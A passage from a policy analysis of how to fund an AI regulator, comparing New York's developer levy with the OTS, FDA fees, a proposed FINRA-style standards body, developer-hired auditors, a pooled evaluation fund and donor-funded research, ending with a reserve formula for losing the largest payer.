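The studies measure the combined effect of fees and deadlines, so they can't show whether the FDA became more lenient because companies paid it. A tax-funded agency with the same deadlines might have rushed too. An AI regulator that charges for testing could avoid part of the problem by promising enough staff rather than a fixed deadline, and by letting evaluators extend a review when the results are unclear.

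### Firms that could choose another regulator

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised American savings banks, known as thrifts, from 1989 to 2011. It covered its costs by charging them fees based on their size and condition. Thrifts had to pay these fees, but they could move to another federal or state regulator by changing their legal charter. The OTS's income therefore depended partly on attracting and keeping large thrifts.

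Countrywide, the country's largest mortgage lender, moved its bank from another federal regulator to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) in March 2007. Washington Mutual was already the biggest thrift the OTS supervised, with about $300 billion in assets, and paid 12 to 15 per cent of the agency's income. Washington Mutual failed in September 2008, the largest bank failure in US history.

The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in 2011 that examiners at the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) had recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual over five years. The agency's leaders took no formal enforcement action until 2008, and its director had called the bank a "constituent". The subcommittee concluded that this weak supervision contributed to the bank's failure. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission also criticised the agency's supervision of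 the insurer AIG. Congress had already decided in 2010 to abolish the OTS and divide its work among other regulators.

The case fits the theory that fee income made the agency lenient, but doesn't prove it. The commission also found serious failures at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which depended on annual votes in Congress for its funding and did not charge the largest firms it supervised in this way.

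Research on other banks gives mixed support to the concern that fees make regulators lenient. Roni Kisin and Asaf Manela, in a working paper, used sudden changes in the rates that federal regulators charged and found that banks paying higher fees faced more lenient regulation. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues (2014) studied banks that federal and state officials inspected in turn. Only the state agencies charged these banks for inspections, and federal officials downgraded the banks almost twice as often as state officials did. Agarwal's group attributed much of the difference to state officials' concern for the local economy and to differences in resources, rather than to officials' career interests.

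An AI developer can't choose a different regulator for its obligations in New York, which is an important difference from the OTS. But if eight developers shared the levy equally, each would pay 12.5 per cent, about the same share that Washington Mutual paid the OTS. A future system with several approved supervisors would have to stop developers from choosing the most lenient one.

### Regulators that depend on yearly political decisions

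Tax-funded regulators don't rely on particular payers, but politicians can still cut their budgets or change their priorities. In June 2025, the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute CAISI and put new emphasis on helping American companies compete.

Fees don't fully protect a regulator from political decisions about its staff and funding. ITIF reports that the Trump administration eliminated 3,500 FDA positions, nearly a fifth of the workforce, even though industry fees covered most of the cost of drug review. The FDA can also collect drug fees only if Congress funds the agency above a minimum level, a condition meant to stop fees from replacing tax money. When Congress failed to pass a budget in October 2025, the FDA could keep working with leftover fee income but could not accept new applications that required a fee.

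A regulator funded by a levy can still be vulnerable to pressure from the firms it supervises if legislators must approve its spending each year. The Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight supervised just two mortgage companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and charged them a compulsory levy, but it could not spend the money without Congress's annual approval. In 2006 the office reported that Fannie Mae's managers had used lobbyists to seek a clause in a spending bill that would have cut the office's funding until the government replaced its director. In 2008 Congress created a new regulator and let it charge the companies without an annual vote.

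That solution gives up some democratic control. The OTS also set its own budget without a vote in Congress, so freeing a regulator from legislators doesn't guarantee that it will be independent of the firms that fund it. As a compromise, the legislature could approve an AI regulator's budget for three years at a time, with annual reports on spending. Developers would have fewer chances to lobby for cuts, and legislators could still object to waste.

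### Demis Hassabis's proposed standards body

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body for frontier AI in July 2026. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises brokerage firms and charges them for it. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he says the new body's funding should be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry", so that it can afford top technical staff and computing power for large tests. He doesn't say how companies would divide the cost or whether they would have to pay.

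The body would also choose a set of benchmark tests, set the thresholds at which a model counts as "Frontier-class" and update them regularly. Developers of such models would be "Frontier Labs", and other developers would be exempt. If only Frontier Labs paid, the body would decide who funds it. It could lower the thresholds to raise more money, and established laboratories on its board could use the same power to impose costs on smaller competitors. Requiring a legislature or a federal agency to approve each change could reduce both risks.

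At first, laboratories would voluntarily share their models up to 30 days before release. Once the testing method had proved reliable, a model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The 30-day limit could create the kind of deadline pressure that Carpenter's group found in drug reviews. Hassabis also expects the laboratories to help develop the first tests, but he wants the body to create its own secret tests later so that developers cannot train models to pass them.

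Fortune (2026) reported that several technology executives endorsed the idea, including Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency with the power to block a model's release from the start, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). That would take the final decision away from an industry-funded body, but it would not settle who should fund the agency.

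Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, accept that a body based on FINRA could work, but object to letting AI companies pay for the standards that will govern them. They propose funding those standards entirely from neutral, non-industry sources and letting companies pay for shared testing equipment. Other institutions would carry out the evaluations. Companies would commit both money and access to their models, including unreleased ones, for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

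FINRA's board must have more public members than industry members, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that public members can develop conflicts of interest over time. Hassabis asks for independent technical experts and open-source representatives on the AI body's board but does not say whether they would form a majority.

The version the companies later pursued has weaker safeguards. After a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to create the Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), which cites a report in The Information. They hoped to launch it by early 2027. FINRA works under the SEC, and federal law requires most firms that deal in securities with the public to join. Without an equivalent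 law, an AI developer that disliked the authority's findings could leave and stop paying, so the authority would be much like the voluntary funds developers have already tried.

### Auditors that developers hire themselves

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. Developers will hire their own auditors, so the state doesn't need to raise a levy for this work. But an auditor that wants to be rehired has a reason to avoid displeasing the developer.

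Under the federal FRONTIER Act, large developers would likewise hire their own auditors, and very large ones would also hire a licensed verifier. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Representative Trahan's office, the verifier could see unredacted records at any time and would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill prohibits verifiers from materially misrepresenting their findings, and Congress's audit office would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry.

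These safeguards are useful, but the developer would still choose its own verifier from the licensed ones, which would recreate the OTS's problem in a private market. A verifier with three equally large clients would lose a third of its income if one left, more than twice the share of the OTS's income that came from Washington Mutual. The government could revoke a verifier's licence for poor work, but a verifier that interpreted uncertain evidence in its clients' favour might never do anything clearly wrong.

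Credit ratings before the 2008 crisis are a well-known warning about assessors paid by the firms they assess. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could switch agencies if they disliked the rating. Kalkar and colleagues argue that this helped securities built on risky mortgages get top ratings. The comparison is imperfect because rating agencies had many products to rate and a long record of defaults to learn from. A verifier of frontier models has little such history, which gives it more room to adopt its client's view.

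The legislature could require developers to change verifiers every three years and forbid verifiers from selling them other services. A verifier would then have less to gain from pleasing a client, although it would still need to persuade the next one to hire it. The government could also publish each verifier's record, including how often later incidents contradicted its conclusions, so that the public could compare results more easily.

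The voluntary White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 gives developers still more freedom. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and aim to have an independent board committee at each company review compliance by the end of January. Those steps may improve oversight within the companies, but a company could still choose an agreeable auditor or withdraw from the accord without breaking a law.

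### A pooled fund with assigned evaluators

A pooled fund separates paying for an evaluation from choosing who does it. Kalkar and colleagues propose a system in which:

- a designation body decides which evaluators are qualified;
- a fund administrator with separate governance collects compulsory fees from companies in advance;
- evaluators submit plans for the work, and an independent committee assigns one of them;
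- the administrator pays the evaluator as it completes agreed stages, whatever the result.

A company could object to an evaluator that had a conflict of interest or lacked expertise, but could not choose a replacement. A protected reserve would pay for repeat tests and incident investigations, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. A publicly accountable body would approve the budget and fees.

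The proposal borrows parts of its funding system from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The PCAOB inspects the firms that audit public companies, and the SEC approves its budget. Most of its money comes from a compulsory fee on public companies and brokers, which buy audits, rather than from the audit firms it inspects. An AI fund would lack that separation, because developers would pay for evaluations of their own models. The PCAOB also collects from thousands of companies, so it depends less on any single payer than a fund with five to twelve payers would.

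The PCAOB also does not assign auditors. Public companies still hire and pay their own, so the board is a precedent for collecting the money but not for assigning auditors, the more unusual half of the proposal.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives better evidence on assignment. Industrial plants there normally hired their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly moved some plants to a system that assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors repeated some measurements, and later the auditors could earn more for accuracy. Under the ordinary system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

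The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone. Inspectors could also check an auditor by measuring the same chimney again, but nobody has an equally reliable way to measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon. An AI fund would need to pay two evaluators to test the same model occasionally, and to investigate when they disagreed.

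A pool would also have trouble finding evaluators that do no other work for developers. If only three organisations could test for biological risks and two had contracts with large developers, the committee would have only one independent evaluator to choose. Kalkar and colleagues propose spending some of the fund on training and on new evaluators, which might help after a few years. In the meantime, a small government testing team may be easier to keep independent than a market with so few evaluators.

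### Donations behind New York's evaluation centre

New York's new centre at Binghamton University relies partly on private donors and receives no money from the levy. EIN Presswire's *Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton* carries the governor's announcement of a $30 million gift from a group led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg LP, and $25 million in capital from the State University of New York. Secunda also chairs the board of Empire AI, the state's computing partnership. ABC Color's *Nueva York crea el primer centro estatal de EE.UU* (2026) reports that Empire AI is backed by about $340 million in public money and $160 million in private investment.

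These donations differ from fees that developers pay to their own evaluator. A donor can't easily take back money already given, and Bloomberg is not one of the leading frontier developers. But a $30 million gift spread over ten years provides only $3 million a year, so the centre may soon need more money and could come under pressure to please possible donors. That pressure would matter because, besides doing academic research, the centre will help the state's AI office review companies' safety frameworks, as The Paypers reported.

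The state could publish a full list of donors and refuse gifts from registered developers and their major investors. It should also ask researchers who review a framework to disclose any grants, consulting work or shares connected with the developer. A developer might still gain influence without giving the centre money, by offering some researchers early access to a model they could not otherwise study.

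### Five checks on a funding arrangement

The table compares the levy and the main proposals using the same checks. An "exit reserve" is money that keeps the work going when a payer leaves.

| Arrangement | Who approves the budget | Must developers pay? | Can a developer choose its evaluator? | Largest payer's share | Exit reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's levy | Legislature | Yes | No | 12.5% if eight pay equally | None in the Act |
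| Hassabis's standards body | Not specified | Not specified | No, if one body runs the tests | Not specified | Not specified |
| Illinois audits | Developer and auditor agree a price | Yes, from 2028 | Yes | All of each audit's cost | None reported |
| FRONTIER Act verifiers | Developer and verifier agree a price | Yes, for very large developers | Yes, among licensed verifiers | All of each assessment's cost | None |
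| Kalkar and colleagues' pooled fund | A publicly accountable body | Yes | No | Depends on the fee scale | Proposed, but without an amount |

New York does well on the first three checks. Its developers have no formal role in setting the office's budget, they must pay, and they can't switch to a rival regulator. Its weakness is the small number of payers. Even with equal shares, a levy needs at least seven payers to keep every share below 15 per cent, the largest share that Washington Mutual paid to the OTS. If the five example developers split the bill in proportion to group revenue, P would pay 56 per cent.

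A cap could reduce P's share, but it would not create more payers. The office therefore needs to be able to lose its largest payer without having to stop work. It can estimate the reserve it needs as:

reserve = annual cost × largest payer's share × months needed to replace the money ÷ 12

Suppose the office costs $20 million a year and needs six months to send corrected bills and collect the money. If P paid 56 per cent of that cost, the reserve would have to be about $5.6 million. A 40 per cent cap would lower the reserve to $4 million, and equal shares among five developers would lower it to $2 million.

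New York could guarantee the office's income for those six months instead of collecting this money in advance. The guarantee would work best as a permanent part of the law, because if legislators had to renew it in every budget, a developer that wanted a weaker regulator could lobby against it and then threaten to leave.
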